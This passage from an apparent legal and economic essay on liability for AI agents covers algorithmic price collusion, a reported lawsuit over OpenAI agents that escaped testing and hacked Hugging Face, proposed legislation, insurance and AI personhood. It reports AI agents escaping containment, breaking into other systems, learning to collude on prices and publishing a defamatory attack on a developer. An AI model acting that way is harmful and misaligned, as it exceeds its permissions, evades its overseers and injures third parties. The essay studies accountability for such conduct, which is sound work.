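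*Coscia* shows that prosecutors can prove a plan that a person made before the program ran. But both kinds of evidence against Coscia, the specification and the programmer's testimony, existed because someone had to write the program. If he had told an AI agent to trade profitably and it had discovered spoofing on its own, neither would have existed. Prosecutors would have had to look at what he did afterwards, such as whether he saw the pattern of cancelled orders and left the agent running.

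*Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about a cryptocurrency trading program, has the same limit, because the majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That was a civil dispute about mistake, but a criminal court that used the same method on the insurer's agent would be examining the knowledge of a programmer who had never heard of the builder, and would find no criminal intent.

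### Prices that nobody agreed to fix

When pricing software raises prices, there may be no offence to prosecute even if everyone knows what happened. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy between separate parties. Rivals who agree on a price can go to prison, but rivals who watch each other's prices and choose not to undercut them, without any agreement, do not break that law, although their customers may pay just as much.

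Using software to carry out an illegal agreement does not shield the people who made it from liability. David Topkins, who sold posters through Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty in 2015 to using pricing algorithms to fix prices with other sellers. He had agreed to the scheme with them and written code to carry it out, which gave prosecutors the evidence of intent they needed.

Software can also learn to keep prices high by itself. In a 2020 article in the *American Economic Review*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues put simple learning programs in charge of competing firms in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They learned to charge more than competitive prices and to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary price war, after which prices gradually rose again. Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that hardly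 changed, so some economists doubted that it would happen outside a simulation.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Sara Fish and colleagues, describes simulations in which two competing language model agents were each given ordinary instructions to seek long-run profit. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. How far above depended on the wording of the instructions, even though none of them mentioned collusion. The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had apparently adopted pricing algorithms, but not after only one had. They had to infer which stations had adopted the software from changes in how the stations set prices.

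The missing guilty mind matters less in pricing than in hacking. A claims handler who breaks into a server commits a crime, but when an agent does it, no person has the required intent. Two human managers who match each other's prices without an agreement, by contrast, commit no crime. Judges have left this conduct alone partly because they cannot sensibly order a shop to ignore its competitor's prices. That was easier to accept when sellers found it hard to keep prices up without talking, especially when there were many of them and their costs kept changing. If agents make it easy, the case for requiring an agreement weakens.

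OpenAI's agents built their own message boards during tests, and pricing agents at two companies might one day negotiate in a similar way. In contract law, two programs can bind their owners to a deal that no human has read. A criminal court would still ask which person joined the conspiracy, so the same messages could create a valid contract without anyone having committed a crime.

### LASST v. OpenAI

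On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face. The lawsuit tests whether a hacking law applies to a company whose agents broke into another company's systems without being told to. It appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

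LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which, unlike the federal law, covers causing a computer to be accessed as well as accessing it directly. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's computers "or cause[d] [them] to be accessed". LASST therefore does not need to argue that an agent's login was OpenAI's own. It still has to show knowledge, and *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's staff or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

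The dates are LASST's best evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of its complaint, the agents had reached the internet by 26 May and controlled an internal OpenAI server on 26 June. OpenAI took that server offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and the agents moved against Hugging Face three days later. This supports a claim that OpenAI was reckless. Knowledge is harder to prove, because staff who knew that agents had escaped before did not necessarily know that they would break into another company.

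LASST also cites AB 316, the California law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, and argues that OpenAI is responsible because it both developed and deployed the agents. But AB 316 only removes a defence. If the plaintiff has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", OpenAI can deny that anyone knew without mentioning autonomy. The law also concerns harm that AI has allegedly caused "to the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

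LASST may not have the right to sue. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that, as far as LASST knows, no autonomous agent has hacked it. It sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs enforce other laws if they have lost money or property themselves. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public, and held three briefings. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case the California Medical Association brought against the insurer Aetna, that diverting staff time to counter an unfair practice can count as a loss. The court hearing LASST's case will have to decide whether time spent explaining an attack on another company also counts.

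Hugging Face would not have this difficulty, but it indicated that it would not take legal action, and Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, decided it was important that "somebody do it". Nvidia had by then agreed to buy Hugging Face. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026) adds that OpenAI had tried to invest 100 million dollars in the company after the attack, though the talks failed. A victim that does business with AI developers may have good reasons not to sue one. If the law depends on victims to enforce it, those reasons make it less likely that anyone will hold a developer to account, even when its liability is clear.

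LASST has asked for an injunction rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's systems, either directly or through its agents. Like the statute, it would cover only knowing access, so OpenAI's agents could unexpectedly break into another system without OpenAI violating the order. LASST's request for an order against unfair practices may matter more, because a court can find a practice unfair without finding that anyone committed a crime. LASST argues that OpenAI unfairly leaves others to bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. Whitmer told Axios that he hopes an injunction would push the industry to change how it develops agents.

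OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Dickinson Wright reports that the company points to its published technical report, its slower pace of development and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards. These points are more relevant to whether a court still needs to order anything than to whether the attack was unlawful. By 1 October, the court had not set a date for a first hearing. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described OpenAI as fighting the suit and reported no ruling.

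Three days after Dickinson Wright's note, non-profits including Public Citizen made a bigger demand under the same unfair competition law. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them developing more advanced models, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports. They call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a claim that does not require proof that anyone knowingly hacked anything.

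### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the federal hacking law. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the bill would set separate tests for operators, who run an agent, and for developers.

| | Operator | Developer |
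|---|---|---|
| What the company must have known | That it was running the agent | That the agent could hack, or had reason to know this |
| What must have gone wrong | The agent recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking | The company failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking |

Neither test requires proof that anyone intended the break-in, the requirement that defeats a prosecutor under the present Act. But the operator's test is awkward if it asks whether the agent was reckless, because recklessness means consciously ignoring a risk and the law does not recognise consciousness in software. Hawley's own account avoids this problem because it attributes the recklessness to a person or company. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way".

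On that reading, the insurer would probably escape punishment for the first break-in, since it had no warning, but might be guilty of the next. The developer of its agent would face more legal risk. Any model that can write good code can probably do some hacking, so most leading developers have reason to know that their agents could do it. Their liability would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face, so the argument there would be entirely about safeguards, including the monitoring software that it had not turned on.

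The bill's test for developers is close to ordinary negligence, and Murphy says that the heads of large AI companies could face prison, a much harsher penalty than Park's 250-dollar fine. At the Washington panel in October that Keith covered, participants warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful, although they noted that some statutes accept recklessness. Hawley had originally described prosecuting companies that know what their agents can do. Adding "had reason to know" makes it harder for a company to benefit from ignorance, but an executive could also be convicted for something she failed to realise.

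Conservative critics object to the principle. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece, compares the bill to making car manufacturers pay when a robber uses one of their cars to get away. The comparison suits a criminal who uses an AI model to hack, since there is a guilty person to charge, but no criminal was using the model in the Hugging Face case. Other Republicans at the hearing worried about falling behind China. Until courts had decided some cases, developers would not know what counts as reasonable, and they might hold back more than the law required. Hawley wants them to be more careful and thinks that liability would make them so.

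The bill is also limited to hacking, so it would do nothing about pricing agents that keep prices high, or about the suspended claim. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent carries out a cyberattack, and imposing strict liability when such an attack causes death or serious physical injury. Both remedies avoid the question of guilt. They would get money to victims more reliably than a prosecution would, but no executive would have to stand trial.

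The bill is far from becoming law. According to LaCasse, the senators announced plans to introduce it. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that Congress was out of session until after the November elections. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Hawley and Murphy will have to start again in the next Congress.

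## Whether someone behind the agent can pay

A victim who wins a civil suit gets a court order for payment, which is worth little if the defendant has no money. If nobody knows who ran the agent, the victim may never get an order. Air Canada, OpenAI and the insurer with the flooded customer can all be identified and have assets. But a start-up with three employees could run agents for hundreds of clients without enough money to pay for the harm those agents cause, and anyone with a rented server can run an agent under a false name.

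### A loss bigger than the company

Suppose a start-up with 1 million dollars in assets rents claims-handling agents to insurers. Each year there is a 10% chance that one of its agents does something drastic, such as breaking into a hospital's network to check a claim and shutting the network down, which would cost the hospital 10 million dollars. Better testing and monitoring would cost the start-up 300,000 dollars a year and cut the chance to 2%. The expected harm would fall by 800,000 dollars a year, from 1 million to 200,000, so the start-up ought to spend the money.

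But the start-up can't pay out more than the 1 million it owns. It expects to pay 10% of that, or 100,000, without the extra care, and 2%, or 20,000, with it. The extra care would cost 300,000 and save the start-up 80,000, so the start-up doesn't take it.

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis of this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which calls a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay everything it owes. A company with assets *y* that causes harm *h* with probability *p* expects to pay *p* times the smaller of *y* and *h*, instead of *p* times *h*. Such a company also takes on too much risky business. The careless start-up will keep renting out its agents as long as they earn more than the 100,000 it expects to pay, although they cost other people an average of 1 million a year.

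Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A careful company owes nothing under negligence, but under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. Care is therefore worth more to a company under negligence, and some companies with too few assets to make care worthwhile under strict liability will take it under negligence.

| Company's assets | Saving from care, strict liability | Saving from care, negligence | Is care costing $300,000 worth it? |
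|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $80,000 | $100,000 | Under neither rule |
| $3.5 million | $280,000 | $350,000 | Only under negligence |
| $10 million | $800,000 | $1 million | Under both |

This is a drawback of the strict liability that some members of the Singapore working group favoured, but it has to be weighed against their reason for wanting it. In the table, victims are assumed to win whenever they should. If the hospital could prove carelessness only half the time, the middle company would save 175,000 under negligence and stop taking care.

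The same limit applies to *L*, the loss in the formula for the insurer's incentives. A legislature can try to deter companies that are seldom caught by raising *L*, but no fine or award can take more than 5 million dollars from a company that owns 5 million. Companies can also lose things such as future profits, and their managers can go to prison. Shavell lists criminal penalties among the remedies for this problem, and the limit on what a company can pay is a better argument for the prison terms Senator Murphy wants than any claim that executives intend what their agents do.

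### Companies built to be poor

Some owners deliberately keep their companies too poor to pay damages. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man hit by a New York taxi sued its owner, who had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of 10,000 dollars. New York's highest court held that the company's inability to pay was not enough to make the owner personally liable, but it let the victim try again with stronger allegations. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay, but they generally require evidence of abuse beyond a lack of money.

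AI agents suit this arrangement even better than taxis do. A taxi company must at least own a taxi, which a creditor can seize. A company that runs agents can rent the model and the servers by the hour, and the harm it can do depends on which systems its agents can reach. An insurer could buy claims handling from a start-up like this and argue that the start-up was an independent contractor, for whose wrongs a client is not usually liable. The customer with the flooded kitchen could still sue on her policy, but the hospital and the builder could sue only the start-up. Shavell's answer is to extend liability to richer parties who can control the one that causes the harm. An insurer that sets the targets and grants access to the files seems to fit that description well.

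Contracts can push liability the other way, because suppliers of models and agents can make the business customer solely responsible for whatever the software does. This doesn't bind the hospital, which never signed the contract and can still sue the supplier. But the hospital may find the supplier's carelessness harder to prove than the start-up's, and if the hospital wins, the supplier can try to recover the money from the start-up. The loss then falls on the company least able to pay it or fix the model. Japan's government has published model contracts that encourage each side to set out who bears which risk, but they don't cover harm to third parties, according to *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, an article by the law firm Clifford Chance and SoftBank's chief legal officer.

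### An operator without a name

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who maintains Matplotlib. The agent's owner may well be able to pay damages, but Shambaugh doesn't know who that is.

The operator came forward anonymously that month. Shambaugh's own account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces much of the explanation. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several suppliers, so no single company could see everything it did. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. When it reported the angry reaction to its attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.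 It ran for six days after the attack appeared. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* adds that the operator's apology to Shambaugh was conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" him.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent. In all three cases a person set up the accounts, and the six days would be good evidence that this person was careless. But a lawsuit lacks a named defendant. American courts let people sue an unnamed defendant and then demand account records from companies such as GitHub, where the agent worked, but that costs money and the records may not identify anyone. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and chose not to publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt.

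Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists had used "judgment-proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms, and propose separating defendants who cannot pay from those whom nobody can find. A disappearing defendant lowers *q*, the chance of being held to account, almost to zero, while a poor one limits *L*. A rule that companies must hold a minimum amount of money therefore does nothing about an operator who hides, and learning an operator's name doesn't help if they have no money.

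### What liability insurance covers in late 2026

If the start-up had liability insurance, the hospital could collect from the insurer. But judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. If the start-up bought 10 million dollars of cover, nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear itself.

Many companies already have some insurance against AI accidents without intending to. A policy that covers accidents in general also covers those caused by AI unless it excludes them, which the industry calls "silent" cover. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published by the Hindustan Times, cites an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way.

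Underwriters have begun to remove liability cover for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which usually includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that more and more underwriters were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms. AIG and Chubb have the option to use them, although an AIG spokesman told the Journal that the company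 adopts the standard forms automatically. Verisk is considering a further exclusion for AI agents.

Some underwriters have written broader exclusions. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, Berkley's "absolute" version excludes any claim arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity", which seems to include a supplier's use as well as the policyholder's. The article adds that a broad definition can also work against the underwriter, because if the wording could apply to predictive text, a policyholder can argue that it is ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour.

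Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions. The head of its brokerage business wrote to leading insurers that the exclusions would be a "backward step" and said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere. Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026) reports that its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh's opposition is unsurprising because it represents insurance buyers. But RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings, describes a fragmented market that doesn't match how fast companies are adopting AI.

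Other underwriters sell cover for AI risks or plan to. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that Cowbell will offer to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. It is meant to cover cases where an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data, and it can cover claims by outsiders as well as the business's own losses. Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to 50 million dollars. That is plenty for the start-up, whose worst accident costs 10 million, but very little for the largest AI developers. Specialist insurers put those developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions, though these insurers have a commercial interest in high estimates. The head of one of them, Testudo, told the Journal that cover on the scale the largest developers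 want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

The victim's own insurance may be more useful than the operator's. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Hugging Face attack, explains that a typical cyber policy covers a break-in whether the intruder is a person or software. The company that ran the agent might not be able to claim on its own cyber policy, because the damage happened on someone else's system, and its cover for professional errors generally requires that it did something wrong. If only victims' policies pay, the losses fall on their insurers and, through higher premiums, on everyone who might become a victim. Those insurers could try to recover the money from the operator, but they would face the same problem of defendants who cannot pay or cannot be found.

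### Compulsory cover and the nuclear model

Governments could require anyone who runs a risky agent to insure it, as most American states do with cars. Whether this makes agents safer depends on whether the underwriter can check the start-up's testing and monitoring. If it can, a fair premium for 10 million dollars of cover is 200,000 with care and 1 million without, so the start-up pays for care to save 800,000. If it can't, it has to charge the same either way, and the start-up gains nothing by being careful. Underwriters will expect this and charge 1 million, which is everything the start-up owns.

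*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that in the second case, requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets can be better because it leaves their own money at risk. But requiring the start-up to hold $10 million in assets would close it down even if it were careful and its agents were worth more than the harm they caused.

Underwriters can see some of the care that goes into an agent, because they often price AI policies by running simulations to estimate how often the system makes errors. The Journal describes this as a de facto audit. But a company can change an agent's instructions, its access or its underlying model the day after the test, so underwriters would need to watch agents in use or refuse to pay when a company had made changes without telling them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested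 that underwriters could in some circumstances refuse directors' liability cover because of a safety issue that a company had reported internally. The threat of losing cover would be serious, but it would also give executives a reason to keep safety issues out of internal reports.

Some people see nuclear power as a model for covering disasters too large for any one company to pay for. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of an American reactor must buy a fixed amount of private insurance, now about 500 million dollars. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute to a common pool of roughly 16 billion. After the worst accidents, operators give up the right to argue that they weren't at fault. In exchange, the Act limits what the industry owes, and Congress decides what to do about any harm above the limit. Keith reports that the October panel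 in Washington discussed a similar scheme for catastrophic AI risks. Panellists noted that such risks are hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

Shared weaknesses would hurt a pool more than a single insurer might expect. Reactor operators can help pay for one another's accidents because an accident at one plant seldom means an accident at the others. If a flaw in a widely used model made thousands of agents misbehave in the same week, the companies in the pool would all have to pay for their own disasters at once. The nuclear pool also has only a few members, all licensed. A pool of the few companies that build the most advanced models could work the same way, but nobody could collect a contribution from Shambaugh's anonymous critic.

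Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes something close to this, an insurer that the leading AI companies would jointly own. With their own money at stake, the companies would enforce standards and review one another's incidents. Because coverage is hard to price, Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the federal government make insurers estimate the cost of severe AI accidents, as it already does with hypothetical terrorist attacks. Some in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses, leaving taxpayers to pay for them.

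Clifford Chance's proposal would reach smaller companies by requiring those that deploy high-risk AI to buy insurance or pay into a fund. Victims would get money without proving fault as long as the deployer had followed approved procedures. The firm compares this to workers' compensation and New Zealand's accident scheme. Of these arrangements, only a fund could pay a victim whose attacker is never found, provided that its rules allow it. Some motorists' funds already compensate people injured by uninsured drivers. Under an AI fund, careful companies would pay for harm caused by anonymous attackers, who would lose nothing.

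### Making the agent the defendant

If nobody can find or collect from the people behind an agent, a court could in theory hear a case against the agent itself. The agent would need some form of legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property, make contracts and be sued. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that this status is a bundle of rights and duties that a legislature can grant separately. An agent could have the duty to answer for harm without a right to vote or any claim that it is conscious.

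Leibo and colleagues borrow from maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship because its owner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of companies. A court can arrest the ship and, if nobody pays, sell it. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a fixed address, perhaps an entry in a register, so that people could identify it and serve papers on it.

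Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against legal personality for machines in a 2017 article, *Of, for, and by the people*. They warned that people could use an artificial person as a shield, leaving it with liabilities it could not pay. This is an extreme form of Shavell's problem, since the agent's owners would decide how much money to leave in its account.

Shipping law lets people sue a ship itself, which is worthwhile because the ship is expensive and a court can hold it. An AI agent's software may have no resale value, and its owner can run another copy elsewhere. American law has also long let shipowners limit what they owe to the value of the ship after the accident. When the *Titanic* sank, its owners argued that they owed only the value of the lifeboats plus some prepaid fares and freight, about $92,000, against claims of around $16 million. The claimants eventually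 settled for $664,000. The limit applies only if the owner didn't know about the fault that caused the accident, so owners can benefit from not checking for faults.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. An action against a ship does not by itself release the owner, and Leibo and colleagues focus on agents whose owners are dead or unknown. If legal status let victims sue the agent as well as everyone already liable, it could hardly shield anyone, but it would help victims only if the agent had to carry insurance or hold a minimum sum. If the status replaced the owner's liability, the warning by Bryson and her colleagues would apply in full. In the Matplotlib case the agent had no known funds to seize, so a right to sue it would have given Shambaugh very little.

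Several American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying AI personhood, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also make the owner or user responsible for harm that an AI system causes. These laws prevent the liability shield that Bryson and her colleagues feared, but they don't prevent the use of an ordinary shell company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that puts software in charge of it, and then withdraw. Other lawyers think that most states would dissolve a company without any members. But a company with a human member on paper could still own only a bank account and employ nobody, and a state law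 against AI personhood would not apply to it.

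## Whether damages restore answerability or only price the harm

A victim who wins damages from a shell company may never collect the money. Even if every customer wronged by an insurer's AI agent finds out, sues and is paid in full, the insurer may still owe them an explanation.

### A wrong worth paying for

Suppose the insurer saves 5 million dollars a year by laying off the employees who reviewed suspected fraud and giving their work to its agent. The agent makes more mistakes than they did. Each year it wrongly suspends 1,000 honest claims, and each suspension costs the customer 3,000 dollars in rent, interest and distress. The insurer compensates all of them in full, which costs 3 million dollars, and finishes the year 2 million ahead.

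The 5 million has to be a real saving, such as wages. If the insurer had made it by keeping money it owed to customers, those customers would have lost at least 5 million, and compensating them in full would have wiped out the profit.

On the pricing view, the insurer should carry on, because the customers are no worse off and an order to stop would waste 2 million dollars a year. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, introduced the term "liability rule" for such arrangements, in which someone may destroy another person's entitlement if he pays a price set by the state. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, asks why the law should not "permit everything and hold injurers liable for the consequences", and thinks there are good reasons not to.

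The law could let anyone take a man's golf clubs and compensate him afterwards, but a sale shows what the clubs are worth to him at less expense than a trial. An insurer that checks claims by machine could also seek consent in advance, because it already has a contract with every customer. It could offer them a cheaper policy and warn them that the machine will sometimes get a claim wrong, and some would accept. An insurer that suspends claims first and compensates customers later gives them no chance to refuse, although a warning buried in the small print would not give them much of a choice either.

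Cooter's other reason is that money cannot make up for some losses. A parent whose child has died may find it senseless to say that any sum would leave him indifferent. A delayed kitchen is closer to the golf clubs, a loss that money can make up for, but a health insurer's AI agent could just as easily suspend payment for an operation.

Even after the customer with the kitchen has cashed her cheque, she does not know why the agent suspended her claim. It may have flagged her builder or her postcode, or relied on an out-of-date record that will cause the same trouble next year. The insurer may have paid her without removing the suspicion of fraud from her file, where other insurers can find it. She also has no say in whether the agent does the same thing to another 1,000 people. According to Cooter, the defining feature of a liability right is that the injurer is free to decide whether to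 act, provided he pays.

Defenders of the pricing view can reply that full compensation, by definition, leaves the victim as content as if nothing had happened. If the customer minds not knowing the reason, the court should add to her award until she no longer minds. But courts do not do this, and Cooter acknowledges that their methods may leave out distress, exposure to risk and some economic losses. Even in principle, a court needs to know some of the reasons before it can set the amount, because 3,000 dollars may be right if the agent made a random error but is far too little if the insurer has marked her as a fraudster.

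### Prices and sanctions

*Prices and Sanctions*, a 1984 article by Cooter, distinguishes paying for an act from being punished for it. According to a 1985 digest on the Cato Institute's website, a price is money required for doing what the law permits, and a sanction is a penalty for doing what it forbids. A road toll and a speeding fine may both be 50 dollars, but a driver can pay the toll every day, while one who gets a speeding fine every day will soon lose her licence.

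The digest gives a way to tell prices from sanctions when a law is unclear. A price usually rises with the harm, whatever the person's state of mind, while a sanction usually depends on state of mind and may stay the same however much harm results. The cost of an act also jumps at the point where a sanction begins, so most people stay well short of that point and don't respond much to small changes in the sanction's size. Someone who faces a price weighs it against the benefit of the act each time.

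The insurer's payment of 3 million is a price by this test. To make it a sanction, a court would have to base the award on the insurer's gain instead of the customers' losses. An award of 5 million would leave the insurer indifferent between the two courses, and a larger one would give it a reason to stop. Cooter concludes that the gain is the right baseline when the law aims to prevent an act altogether.

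If only 200 of the 1,000 customers sue and each receives 3,000 dollars, the insurer pays 600,000 dollars for 3 million dollars of harm. A court could make the insurer pay for all the harm by awarding each of the 200 customers 15,000 dollars, but it would have to award each of them more than 25,000 dollars to make the suspensions unprofitable.

Whether a price or a sanction suits AI agents depends on what officials know. Cooter recommends a price when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is best for everyone, and a sanction when they know how people ought to behave but cannot easily measure the harm. Delayed payments fit the first case fairly well, since a court can add up hotel bills. Break-ins fit the second, because an agent clearly should stay out of a hospital's network and the cost of leaked records may take years to emerge.

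Cooter reserves heavier damages for intentional wrongs. People who try to obey the law still break it by accident because they cannot monitor themselves perfectly, and he argues that having to pay compensation gives them enough reason to try harder. The insurer's first 1,000 suspensions may have been accidental in this sense. But if it pays for them, keeps the agent as it was and puts another 3 million in next year's budget, it is hard to call the next 1,000 accidental. Nobody at the insurer chose any particular victim, yet its finance department knows roughly how many there will be. The budget is good planning if damages are only a price, but it is evidence against the insurer if the law forbids wrongful suspensions.

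### Ten nurseries in Haifa

Payments can also change how people think about an obligation. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private nurseries in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The nurseries closed at 4 p.m., but parents sometimes came late, so a teacher had to stay with the children. The parents' contract did not mention lateness.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen nurseries announced a fine of 10 shekels (just under 3 US dollars) per child for parents who were 10 or more minutes late. The nurseries added it to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17 they dropped the fine without explanation. The other four nurseries never had one. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per nursery each week, calculated from the researchers' figures.

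| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six nurseries that fined parents in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four nurseries that never did | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the nurseries dropped it. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data cannot rule out either. One is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, they did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and a nursery might have refused to keep their child. Once it was introduced, they had reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they would face. The other is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as generous and tried not to take advantage of her. Once there was a charge, they felt free to buy as much of her time as they liked.

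The explanation based on information applies easily to companies because it doesn't require a conscience. Before anyone has sued over claims that an agent suspended, an insurer does not know whether the suspensions will lead to a few payments, the loss of its licence or a national scandal. If the first cases end in awards of 3,000 dollars and nothing else happens, every insurer learns what to expect. The explanation based on norms requires someone who felt bad about the harm before it had a price. The honest die-rollers in the study by Köbis and colleagues suggest that many managers would feel bad, at least if they had to suspend the claims themselves.

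The fine for late pickup was close to the market price of the extra half-hour, since a baby-sitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time and parents rarely came later than half past four. An economist could say that the increase in lateness did no harm because parents who valued the time paid what it was worth, but the money went to the nursery's owner. The teachers who stayed behind got nothing extra and did not decide whether the fine should continue.

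The experiment is weak evidence about how large companies behave. It covered ten nurseries in one city, the fine was tiny, and parents knew that staff would notice them. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, and mention American nurseries that charge steep fees and seem to have few late parents. A company whose lawyers already treat damages as a running cost also has no sense of obligation left for a fine to displace. But the experiment does support warning regulators that they may do less good by announcing a small, predictable charge for an agent's mistakes than by leaving companies unsure how bad the consequences could be.

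### What a lawsuit can make a company explain

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, law professors at Harvard and Fordham, think that treating a lawsuit as just a way to move money misses its purpose. According to their civil recourse theory, set out most fully in *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020), tort law gives a person who has been wronged the power to confront the wrongdoer in court and demand something from him. They argue that because the state forbids her to take revenge, it owes her another way to respond. She decides whether to use the power to sue, and the damages are what she obtains by using it.

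In Bovens's terms, she can bring the company before a forum without waiting for an official to take an interest. In American federal courts, a plaintiff can require the insurer to hand over documents, including the agent's instructions and the target its manager set. Under Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, she can also name the insurer itself as a witness. It must then choose a person to testify under oath about what the company knows or could reasonably find out about the topics she lists.

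This rule counters an accountability sink by requiring an organisation to produce someone who can explain. A judge can penalise the insurer if it sends an unprepared witness, such as an employee who knows only what the computer decided. The insurer also can't claim that only the agent could explain the decision if the agent's records are on its own servers. Its witness may be unable to say why the model rated one builder's estimate as less reliable than another's, but she can say what goal the company gave the agent, what records it could read, how many complaints came in and who read them.

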